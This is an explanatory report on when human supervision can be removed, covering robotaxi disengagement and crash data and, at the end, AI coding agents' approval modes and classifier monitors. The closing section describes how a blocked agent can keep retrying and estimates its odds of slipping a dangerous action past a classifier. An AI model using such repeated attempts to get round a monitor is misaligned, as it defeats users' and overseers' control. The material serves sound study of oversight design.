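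By this argument, risk can rise as the car improves, but it doesn't have to. If a tenfold improvement in the car raises the chance of a miss from 5% to 20%, the crash rate still falls by 60%. Koopman and Osyk illustrated their argument with hypothetical curves, and Favaro and colleagues write that researchers still need to quantify how automation affects human performance in driving. There is good evidence that automation reduces attention, but the size of the effect in a professional test programme is much less certain.

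A better car can also make supervision easier if it detects its own failures early enough to give the driver a useful warning. Drivers get no such help with failures the car doesn't detect, so a company should count those separately when it decides how much supervision to keep.

### From simulators to professional supervisors

Most of the takeover figures above come from people who were not professional supervisors. In a typical simulator study, a volunteer drives for a short time and expects something to happen. Li and colleagues' participants faced an emergency in each of four runs. That is closer to the first row of the table, where failures are frequent, than to a shift in which nothing has gone wrong for weeks.

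Because nobody can get hurt in a simulator, participants may take more risks or pay less attention than they would on a road. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. The difference may depend on the situation, so researchers cannot correct for it by adding a fixed number of seconds.

The two groups also do different jobs. Participants usually respond to a takeover request, whereas a safety driver may have to notice a failure without any alert. A reaction time of 2.72 seconds after an alarm does not measure how long a safety driver would take to notice that the car has failed to detect a cyclist. Nor does it measure the probability that the driver would notice at all, which Koopman and Osyk's calculation requires.

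Professional drivers could do better or worse than volunteers. They have more training, know the car's weaknesses and may lose their jobs if a camera catches them using a phone. But they repeat the same routes for months and have more time to become complacent. The paid operator supervising the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was not watching the road just before the crash.

A company could measure its drivers' performance directly by staging harmless failures on a closed course. By the same 3/n rule that bounds a car's mishap rate, 150 staged failures without a miss would give 95% confidence that drivers miss no more than 2% of such failures. Drivers would expect the failures if the company staged them all in a few days, so it could instead surprise each of fifty drivers once in each of three widely separated shifts. Even then, drivers could easily guess from the closed course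 that something might happen.

Waymo found that adding a second person to the car, a common precaution, did not solve the problem. The second person sits to the side, without a clear view of the driver's face, and may be busy with other work. In listening sessions, members of working test crews described taking pride in not showing fatigue and being reluctant to report a colleague. Some timed their breaks to suit the other person. Drivers also felt less responsible for noticing their own tiredness because they assumed their colleague would speak up. An experiment with one volunteer in a simulator would not reveal this cause of missed failures.

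## What is measured while a human supervisor is aboard

If a test car drifts towards a parked van and its safety driver grabs the wheel, nobody can know whether the car would have corrected itself or hit the van. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem with automatic safety monitors, where a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary.

The crash record of a supervised trial leaves out every crash the supervisor prevented and includes any the supervisor caused. To separate the car's performance from the supervisor's, developers and regulators have counted takeovers and simulated what would have happened without them.

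### Disengagement counts

From 2014 until the new rules of 2026, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report their disengagements every year. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement counted if the technology detected a failure or if safety required the driver to take control immediately. Companies also had to report the cause, the type of road, who or what ended automated driving, and each car's monthly mileage.

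The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that it did not design its disengagement reports for comparing companies, such as by ranking them on miles per disengagement. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that looked for differences between companies, treating each disengagement as a failure of the car.

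One reason is that someone had to judge whether safety "required" a takeover. A company that told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt could report every takeover, or decide afterwards that most had been unnecessary and leave them out. The scope of the rule was also unclear. The California DMV later described it as covering any deactivation, which is much broader than its wording. Two companies could therefore have reported very different numbers for identical driving.

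The reports also left out driving on private roads, in other states or under a deployment permit. If a company moved its most reliable service from a testing permit to a deployment permit, its reports no longer included that service's miles.

A company could also improve its figure by driving on easier roads. Suppose its cars need a takeover every 1,000 miles in the city and every 10,000 miles on motorways. If it drives 50,000 miles on each in one year, it will have 55 takeovers, or about one per 1,800 miles. If it drives 10,000 miles in the city and 90,000 on motorways the next year, it will have 19, or about one per 5,300 miles. The figure is almost three times as good, although the cars have not changed.

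A company could reduce its disengagements by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, but this would make the trial more dangerous. Inattentive drivers would have the same effect.

The 2026 rules count only takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. This excludes many harmless takeovers, but it could also exclude some of the most informative ones. Software can work as its engineers intended and still misjudge a cyclist's speed. Whether that is a "malfunction" is debatable, and a company that reads the word narrowly might not count the resulting takeover.

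The new hard-braking reports depend less on anyone's opinion. California DMV requires a report when the automation slows a car by at least 3 metres a second (about 7 miles an hour) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The company must also record what the system identified as the reason for braking, and one option is "no recognized object". These reports should reveal cars that brake for shadows, but not cars that fail to detect a pedestrian and so don't brake. They cover only roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more.

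### Replaying the takeovers

Waymo tried to estimate the crashes its safety drivers had prevented around Phoenix in 2019. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), the company's engineers took the car's position, speed and sensor data from the moment before each takeover and simulated what the software would have done over the next few seconds. They used the software version that was running in the car at the time. The newest version might have done better, but partly because the engineers had used those same takeovers to improve it.

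The engineers then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with anyone else's recorded path. An overlap did not always mean that a crash would have happened. Suppose a Waymo car starts to slow for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross, but the safety driver takes over and keeps going, so the car behind has no reason to slow. In the simulation, the Waymo car slows and the car behind follows its recorded path into it, although a real driver would probably have braked. In such cases, the engineers replaced the recorded path with a model of human reactions that they had calibrated on real crashes and near-crashes.

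More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, but 27 did. The cars also had 20 real contacts. In two of these, the safety driver's action had made the impact milder, so Waymo counted the more severe simulated version instead. Its totals were therefore 18 real and 29 simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles.

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
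| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

The real contacts were mostly of a different type from the simulated ones, because a safety driver can do little when somebody runs into the back of a stationary car but can often avoid a car that pulls out of a side road. Crossing and turning collisions also tend to be more dangerous. On comparable American roads they make up 24% of fatal crashes, compared with 5% for rear-end collisions. Schwall and colleagues judged that 17 of Waymo's 47 contacts had at least a 10% chance of causing a minor injury, and 13 of those 17 were simulated, so they would not appear in a record of real crashes.

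The estimate depends heavily on the simulator. If 27 contacts were less than 0.1% of the takeovers, there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles. A simulator that wrongly predicted no contact in one takeover in 1,000 would have missed about as many contacts as it found.

It could also be wrong in the other direction. The model gave each person a single fixed response, although real people vary and a distracted driver reacts late. In one replay, a car was driving the wrong way down the road at night. The engineers assumed that its driver was impaired or exhausted and would not swerve, which is reasonable, though another engineer might have assumed otherwise. They therefore counted a collision.

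Some of the simulator's assumptions can be tested. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) say in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that Waymo used a closed course to check, for example, whether the real car brakes as the simulated one does. They did not think that either simulation or driving could, on its own, justify a confident decision that the car was ready.

With a safety driver aboard, Waymo's cars had about one contact, real or simulated, per 130,000 miles. At that rate, the first 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about half a contact. They produced one, when another driver hit a Waymo car from behind. That result is consistent with the prediction, but it would also have been consistent with a much less accurate one. Even 6.1 million miles could reveal only moderate to large differences in the rate of minor contacts, and Schwall and colleagues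 accept that they give almost no information about how often severe crashes would occur.

### Tesla's trial in Austin

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Jacobs reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that each car carried a "safety monitor" in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene. According to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, Tesla had reported 14 crashes to federal regulators by early 2026.

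The mileage is less certain. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) gives about 700,000 paid miles up to November and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January. The January estimate works out to one crash per 57,000 miles.

Fourteen crashes are few enough for chance to affect the estimated crash rate. If the cars' true average were 7.65 crashes per 800,000 miles, there would be a 2.5% chance of 14 or more over that distance. If it were 23.5, there would be a 2.5% chance of 14 or fewer. Dividing 800,000 miles by these averages gives a 95% confidence interval of one crash per 34,000 to 105,000 miles.

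The range accounts for chance but not for errors in the mileage. At least two of the crashes happened with no passengers aboard. If "paid miles" excludes driving between customers, the cars drove more than 800,000 miles and crashed less often per mile than estimated.

### Which crashes to compare with human drivers

News reports said that Tesla's robotaxis crashed four or eight times as often as human drivers. The first figure uses Tesla's own estimate that a human driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, or 3.5 in 800,000 miles. The second uses one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or 1.6 in 800,000 miles. Jacobs gives a third estimate for human drivers, one crash per 200,000 miles, which allows for crashes not reported to the police. Even the favourable end of the range for Tesla's robotaxis, one crash per 105,000 miles, is worse than all three human rates.

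Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but differences in reporting could explain much of the gap, because robotaxi companies report contacts that a human driver would probably never mention. Tesla at first redacted every crash description as confidential business information, so the public could not tell how many of its 14 crashes were contacts of this kind. It released the descriptions in May 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla had been the only company to withhold them all, arguing that competitors could use them to judge its progress.

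By then there were 17 descriptions. In six of the 14 crashes in the original count, another road user ran into the Tesla, including a pedicab that clipped its mirror at a red light. In six more, the software drove the car into something stationary, such as a chain, a pole or a parked tow truck, though one of these crashes followed a puncture. In the remaining two, a dog ran into the car's path and a remote operator drove the car into a fence. The table shows how the crash rate changes depending on which crashes are counted, again assuming 800,000 miles.

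| Crashes counted | Number | Miles per crash | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported | 14 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Software hit something stationary | 6 | 133,000 | 61,000 to 363,000 |
| Someone was injured | 2 | 400,000 | 111,000 to 3.3 million |

Comparing the second row with the human estimates would be unfair, because the human figures include drivers hit by someone else. That row looks much better for Tesla, and its range includes two of the human estimates. Injuries allow a fairer comparison because people are more likely to report them, but two injuries are too few to support a conclusion. The national rate used in Kalra and Paddock's injury calculation, about one injury per 1.3 million miles, is well inside the range.

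*Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) quotes the transport researcher David Zipper, who wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. He was right, judging by Tesla's evidence from Austin. The robotaxis had far more contacts than estimates for human drivers would predict, but too few injuries for a useful comparison.

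All of these figures also describe the car and its monitor together. Federal crash reports do not record crashes that a monitor prevented, or bad driving that happened to hurt nobody. Within weeks of the launch, people had filmed Tesla's robotaxis driving on the wrong side of the road and braking suddenly. Regulators asked Tesla about the videos, but crash counts do not include such events.

### Crashes under remote operators

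The descriptions also showed that the software was not always driving. In July 2025 a car would not move forward and its monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control and drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026 a monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator drove the car into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that Tesla's remote staff, unlike those of most competitors, can steer a car. Samaa TV reports that Tesla told lawmakers its remote operators can drive a car below 10 miles an hour, so the company doesn't have to wait for staff or emergency services to move it.

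In July 2026 Electrek (2026) reported a third such crash, in Houston. The newsletter Motorhead (2026) reported a total of five by November in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. Tesla reported its automated system as "engaged" in all five, and in two it did not list a remote operator in the driver field. Motorhead found no crashes under a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

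Five crashes could be a lot or very few, depending on how often operators take over, which Tesla does not disclose. The crashes are weak evidence of how well the software steers, but they show that it sometimes gets stuck, and they belong in the safety record of any service that relies on remote drivers.

### Removing the monitors

Tesla began gradually removing monitors on 22 January 2026, and cars with monitors were still having crashes in March. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July and more than a million by 3 September. That day Tesla began giving rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. By October Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without monitors, and Texas had authorised 362 Model Ys and 449 Cybercabs to run driverless (MundoNow, *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras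 su ganancia cae*, 2026).

In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still has a safety driver in every car. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* attributes this to the company's reluctance to share data with the California DMV.

In December 2026 Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether this included supervised driving, so the figure can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

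Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without them up to the end of September. The 24 crashes without monitors occurred over nearly 2 million miles, or about one per 83,000 miles, with a 95% range of 56,000 to 130,000. This range overlaps the one for the first 14 crashes with monitors, so the figures do not show whether removing the monitors made the service safer or more dangerous. They also do not show that the monitors were useless, because the software, the cars and the cities had all changed in the meantime.

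Tesla did not respond to Gioino's questions about the crashes. On its October earnings call, its head of self-driving said Tesla had a "clear path" to millions of vehicles. He also said the main obstacles were still technical and might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). The Cybercab had been in eight crashes about two months after its launch (Loynds, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, 2026).

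### What can be established before the supervisor leaves

A supervised trial is better at showing that a car is not ready than at showing that it is. If the software often hits things with a supervisor aboard, it will probably do no better alone. A clean record is weaker evidence, because the supervisor may have prevented crashes. Tesla had driven about 16 times California's minimum of 50,000 miles when it began removing monitors, but even that record could not show how the cars would perform without monitors.

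A company can learn more from the same miles if it logs every takeover, with the reason, and replays it in simulation using the software that was running at the time. It should calculate the contact rate with and without the simulated contacts. For Waymo in 2019, the rate was about one contact per 130,000 miles with them and one per 340,000 without. If a car is good enough even at the higher rate, the decision to remove the driver depends less on the simulator. If it is good enough only at the lower rate, someone outside the company should check the replays first.

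Some of the car's abilities go untested while a supervisor is aboard, such as noticing that it needs help. In the two Austin crashes under remote operators, the monitor noticed this first. A short replay cannot show whether the car would have noticed by itself, because the car may be stuck for several minutes. The company can test this by telling supervisors to stay silent whenever a car stops in a safe place and recording whether the car calls for help.

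Engineers can also use the contact rate from the replays to set a limit on contacts in the first driverless stage. At one contact per 130,000 miles, a fleet would have about eight in its first million miles. If that rate is right, the chance of fifteen or more is less than 2%, so that many would be a good reason to put the supervisors back while engineers find out what the replays missed.

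## Crash rates after the human supervisor is removed

Waymo's first 65,000 driverless miles included one contact, too little data to test the company's predictions. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles. Waymo publishes this mileage by city, along with the crashes and a comparison with human drivers. Other companies publish little or none of their mileage, so most of the public evidence on how often driverless cars crash comes from Waymo.

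### How Waymo makes the comparison

The crash data come from reports that companies have had to file since 2021 under a Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo sorts the crashes into three overlapping groups: those in which anyone reported an injury, those in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and those in which someone suffered a serious injury or died. It counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its car.

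Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in police crash records by the miles that such vehicles drove in the same counties. It leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven relatively little. It counts vehicles instead of crashes because an average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by total mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

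Waymo then weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate, because federal researchers estimate that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. It has no comparable estimate for airbag and serious-injury crashes, so it does not raise those rates, which probably favours the human drivers.

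Each result comes with a 95% confidence interval, which does not allow for errors in these adjustments.

### Results by severity and type of crash

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an early study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

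The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles, enough for the first statistical conclusions about serious injuries. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers in all three severity groups. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, with 96% fewer injury crashes (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76% to 98%). Waymo's cars did not have a significantly higher rate than human drivers for any of the 11 crash types.

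The figures up to June 2026 are similar. Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected at the human rate. They were also in 82% fewer airbag crashes. They were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death instead of 58, a 95% reduction. Three crashes are consistent with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, so the real reduction could be between 85% and 99%.

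| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

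*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reviewed reports of 78 Waymo crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. A driverless car can do little to prevent most of these collisions.

### Checks from outside the company

Waymo's staff chose these methods and wrote the papers, and the company benefits from a good result. But it publishes its mileage and identifies every crash, so others can repeat the work.

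*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. The researchers read the companies' written accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer (interval 60% to 75%) than the roughly 200 expected at the human rate. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one, but that figure is based on two crashes.

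Teoh and colleagues also found that, in two-vehicle crashes, other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. The estimate is based on only 13 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher.

The IIHS study still depends on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions, and such descriptions may be misleading. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to determine from all the self-driving companies' accounts which vehicle had struck the other. The model identified the self-driving car as the striking vehicle in only seven of the 26 crashes where separately recorded contact points indicated that it was. The companies' wording seems to have misled the model. People might read the accounts more carefully, and the wording affects who appears to have hit whom more than whether a crash took place.

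Insurance claims depend less on the company's own reporting, because the claimants are outsiders with a financial reason to come forward. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25 million driverless miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These were liability claims, so they leave out crashes for which the car's owner was not liable.

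About half of the crashed Waymos in the IIHS study were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes above a set severity injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers, and that empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. But empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's advantage, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

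### Which human drivers to compare with

The choice of benchmark can change the size of the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

The choice of human benchmark has a larger effect in San Francisco. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. The IIHS rate covers the whole urban area and is not corrected for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than humans by Waymo's method and 76% fewer by the IIHS method. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the IIHS method found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco.

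Californian police records miss many crashes without injuries, which makes human drivers look safer and may partly explain the 35%. Waymo (2025) cited this problem when it stopped displaying police-reported crashes on its website. The reason is sound, but the company also removed a comparison with a less impressive result, though it still offers the data for download.

Crash rates also vary with time of day. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined crash records with hourly traffic data and found that between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers crashed 2 to 4.8 times as often as average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times as often at weekends. Only 1.5% of human driving happens in those hours, but Waymo's share is four times as large, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). Humans driving at the same times and places as Waymo would have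 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles (interval 77% to 88%).

This is a fairer comparison with the drivers actually on the road at night, some of whom are drunk or exhausted. Waymo estimates that more than half of the injury crashes it avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would want a different benchmark, but Waymo reports that no suitable public data exist for taxi or ride-hailing drivers. Teoh and colleagues also point out that crashing less often than people do, on average, does not make a car "safe".

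### Software that changed throughout

The 271.3 million miles cover many versions of Waymo's software and more than one generation of sensors. Waymo pools these miles because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each part to support firm conclusions.

The reduction in injury crashes was still 82% in the figures up to March 2026, when the total had reached 220 million miles (Waymo (2026)). An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

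A cumulative figure responds slowly to a bad update. If new software had doubled the injury-crash rate throughout April, May and June 2026, the reduction since the start would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. The cumulative record is good evidence that Waymo's way of developing and checking software has worked so far, but much weaker evidence about the version running today. Quarterly figures would reveal a problem sooner, but with wider uncertainty intervals.

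### Deaths and the 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo was driving about 51 million miles a quarter, so it must have reached that distance in early July 2026, but it still hasn't passed the test.

The required miles must be free of deaths, but Waymo's were not. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death still counts because human death rates also include crashes involving blameless drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports a death in Dallas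 in August 2026, after a car struck a man and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

The 275 million mile figure also assumes the average death rate on all American roads in 2013. Waymo's study of 50 urban areas found that drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. Surface streets were 2.3 times as dangerous as freeways. In a city with a third of the national average death rate, a company would have to drive three times as far to pass the same test.

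The IIHS data allow a more local estimate. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six by the end of June 2026. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and a difference of one could change the conclusion. At the human rate, the chance of one or fewer is about 2%, so that result would be fairly strong evidence of an improvement. The chance of two or fewer is about 6%, which just misses the usual 5% threshold.

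Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough to compare deaths directly. It has reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how its software would have driven in them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results and the fall in serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, but the simulation depends on assumptions about how everyone else would have reacted.

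### What a crash rate leaves out

Crash rates leave out failures that don't cause a collision, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* describes how Waymos angered San Francisco's emergency officials by repeatedly getting in the way of their vehicles. In December 2025, a power cut in the city left Waymos stalled in the streets.

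Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo not approved for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. This crash would not count under Waymo's rules. The rule is fair in one sense, because police records also omit vehicles that nobody hit, but stopping in a bad place is one of the main ways a cautious driverless car can endanger others.

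Some dangerous behaviour rarely leads to a crash. In 2025, Austin's school district listed 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses, once while a pupil was still in the road. Waymo updated its software and issued a recall, which for software is a formal notice of a safety defect and its fix. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the district recorded at least five more cases after the update. In November 2026, federal investigators began examining whether the fix had worked.

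Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. The first came after an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio on 20 April and a creek swept it away (WSOC-TV, *Recall alert*, 2026). On faster roads, the software would slow down for deep water but might not stop. The recall covered 3,791 cars.

Another recall concerned police officers directing traffic. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the recall filings, says that a Waymo correctly stopped for an officer's signal in May. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had recognized the signal but stopped responding to it once the officer was out of sight. The other two recalls were about freeways.

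### A new operating domain

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. One of its engineering directors told reporters that freeway collisions are more severe because of the speed, and that roadworks and police activity can differ from those on city streets.

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. The company paused its freeway service and in June recalled 3,871 cars. In total, Waymos entered closed freeways at least 13 times, six of them in Phoenix, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). The recall filing, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), said the software failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo returned to freeways in late July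 after an update.

The update did not solve the problem. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more Waymos entered closed freeway lanes. On 6 November the company restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. Also that month, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and officers had to block its path.

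On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company must show that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed its second freeway recall of the year, before it had finished a remedy. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, in effect returning to an earlier stage there while remaining driverless on city streets.

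Waymo replied that nobody had crashed or been hurt in the roadworks incidents on US 101, and its overall record remained excellent. That record provides very little evidence about freeway safety, because the published comparison excludes freeways. Including them might not have helped, because a low crash rate over many miles can hide a high rate over a few. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles on city streets with 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, and 2 million on a new type of road with 7 per million. The combined rate is 0.82, which is still 78% below Waymo's human benchmark, even though the rate on the new roads is ten times the rate on city streets.

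The lack of collisions was also weak reassurance. Even if the 11 entries in October and November had been independent, 11 without a collision would be consistent with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry. Road workers on foot would be most at risk.

Officials could count a car driving into a closed lane as a failure without waiting for a collision. A gate for a new domain should therefore include such failures as well as crashes. California now requires 25,000 more test miles for a new type of road, but a car could cover that distance and meet few closed lanes. Requiring a company's cars to handle 60 different closures in a row correctly would give 95% confidence that they fail at no more than 5% of closures. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 300 closures in a row.

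## Staged trials and usage data for AI agents

Waymo's test cars have trained specialists behind the wheel, but an AI agent's supervisor is usually its customer, who can change the level of supervision in a second. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can press Shift+Tab to switch between having the agent ask permission for actions and letting it act without asking.

Most of the public evidence on how people give agents more autonomy comes from coding agents, because programmers adopted agents first. These agents edit files, run commands and fetch web pages, often on a computer that also holds passwords and has access to a company's live systems.

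### From approving each action to running unattended

In the most closely supervised mode, the agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder, and waits for the user to approve it. Developers often add a sandbox, in effect an operating domain enforced by software, which limits where the agent can write files and whether it can reach the network. *Agent approvals & security*, an OpenAI guide to its coding agent Codex, treats the sandbox, which determines what the agent can do, as a separate layer from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask.

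The next mode replaces the user's approval with that of a second AI model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing model checked them instead and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those rejections, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

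*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's version, in which harmless actions such as reading a file run immediately and a classifier model reviews riskier ones first. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A blocked agent may try another approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

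The limit matters because an agent can keep trying. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, and each miss is independent, an agent has a 43% chance of getting at least one dangerous action through in three attempts and an 84% chance in ten.

In the least supervised mode, an agent works for hours or days while nobody approves its individual actions. Trajectory-level monitoring is meant for this situation, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something the user would have refused. The monitor may be able to pause the agent until a person has reviewed its actions. If harm has occurred, the user can try to reverse it by restoring earlier files, and the developer can withdraw the model. Restoring files works well for code, since programmers keep old versions, but it can't undo a sent email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8%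 of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, or about 8,000, were irreversible.

Anthropic extended auto mode to customers in stages. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a research preview on the Team plan. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Team plan and two individual plans, while large companies still had to opt in. A later release made it the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Each step increased exposure, as adding cars does for a robotaxi company.

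### How often people and classifiers miss a dangerous action

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission requests. That is an easy standard to meet. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

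For one test, a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The experiment measured the kind of decline in vigilance that Koopman and Osyk, writing about a different job, could only illustrate with hypothetical curves.

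A second check by a human would have added little. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of those. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have rejected about 16.

The testers were not protecting their own work, and a programmer with a live database at stake might read more carefully. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently still exercise judgement on larger decisions, so developers may get more useful supervision by asking people to review plans.

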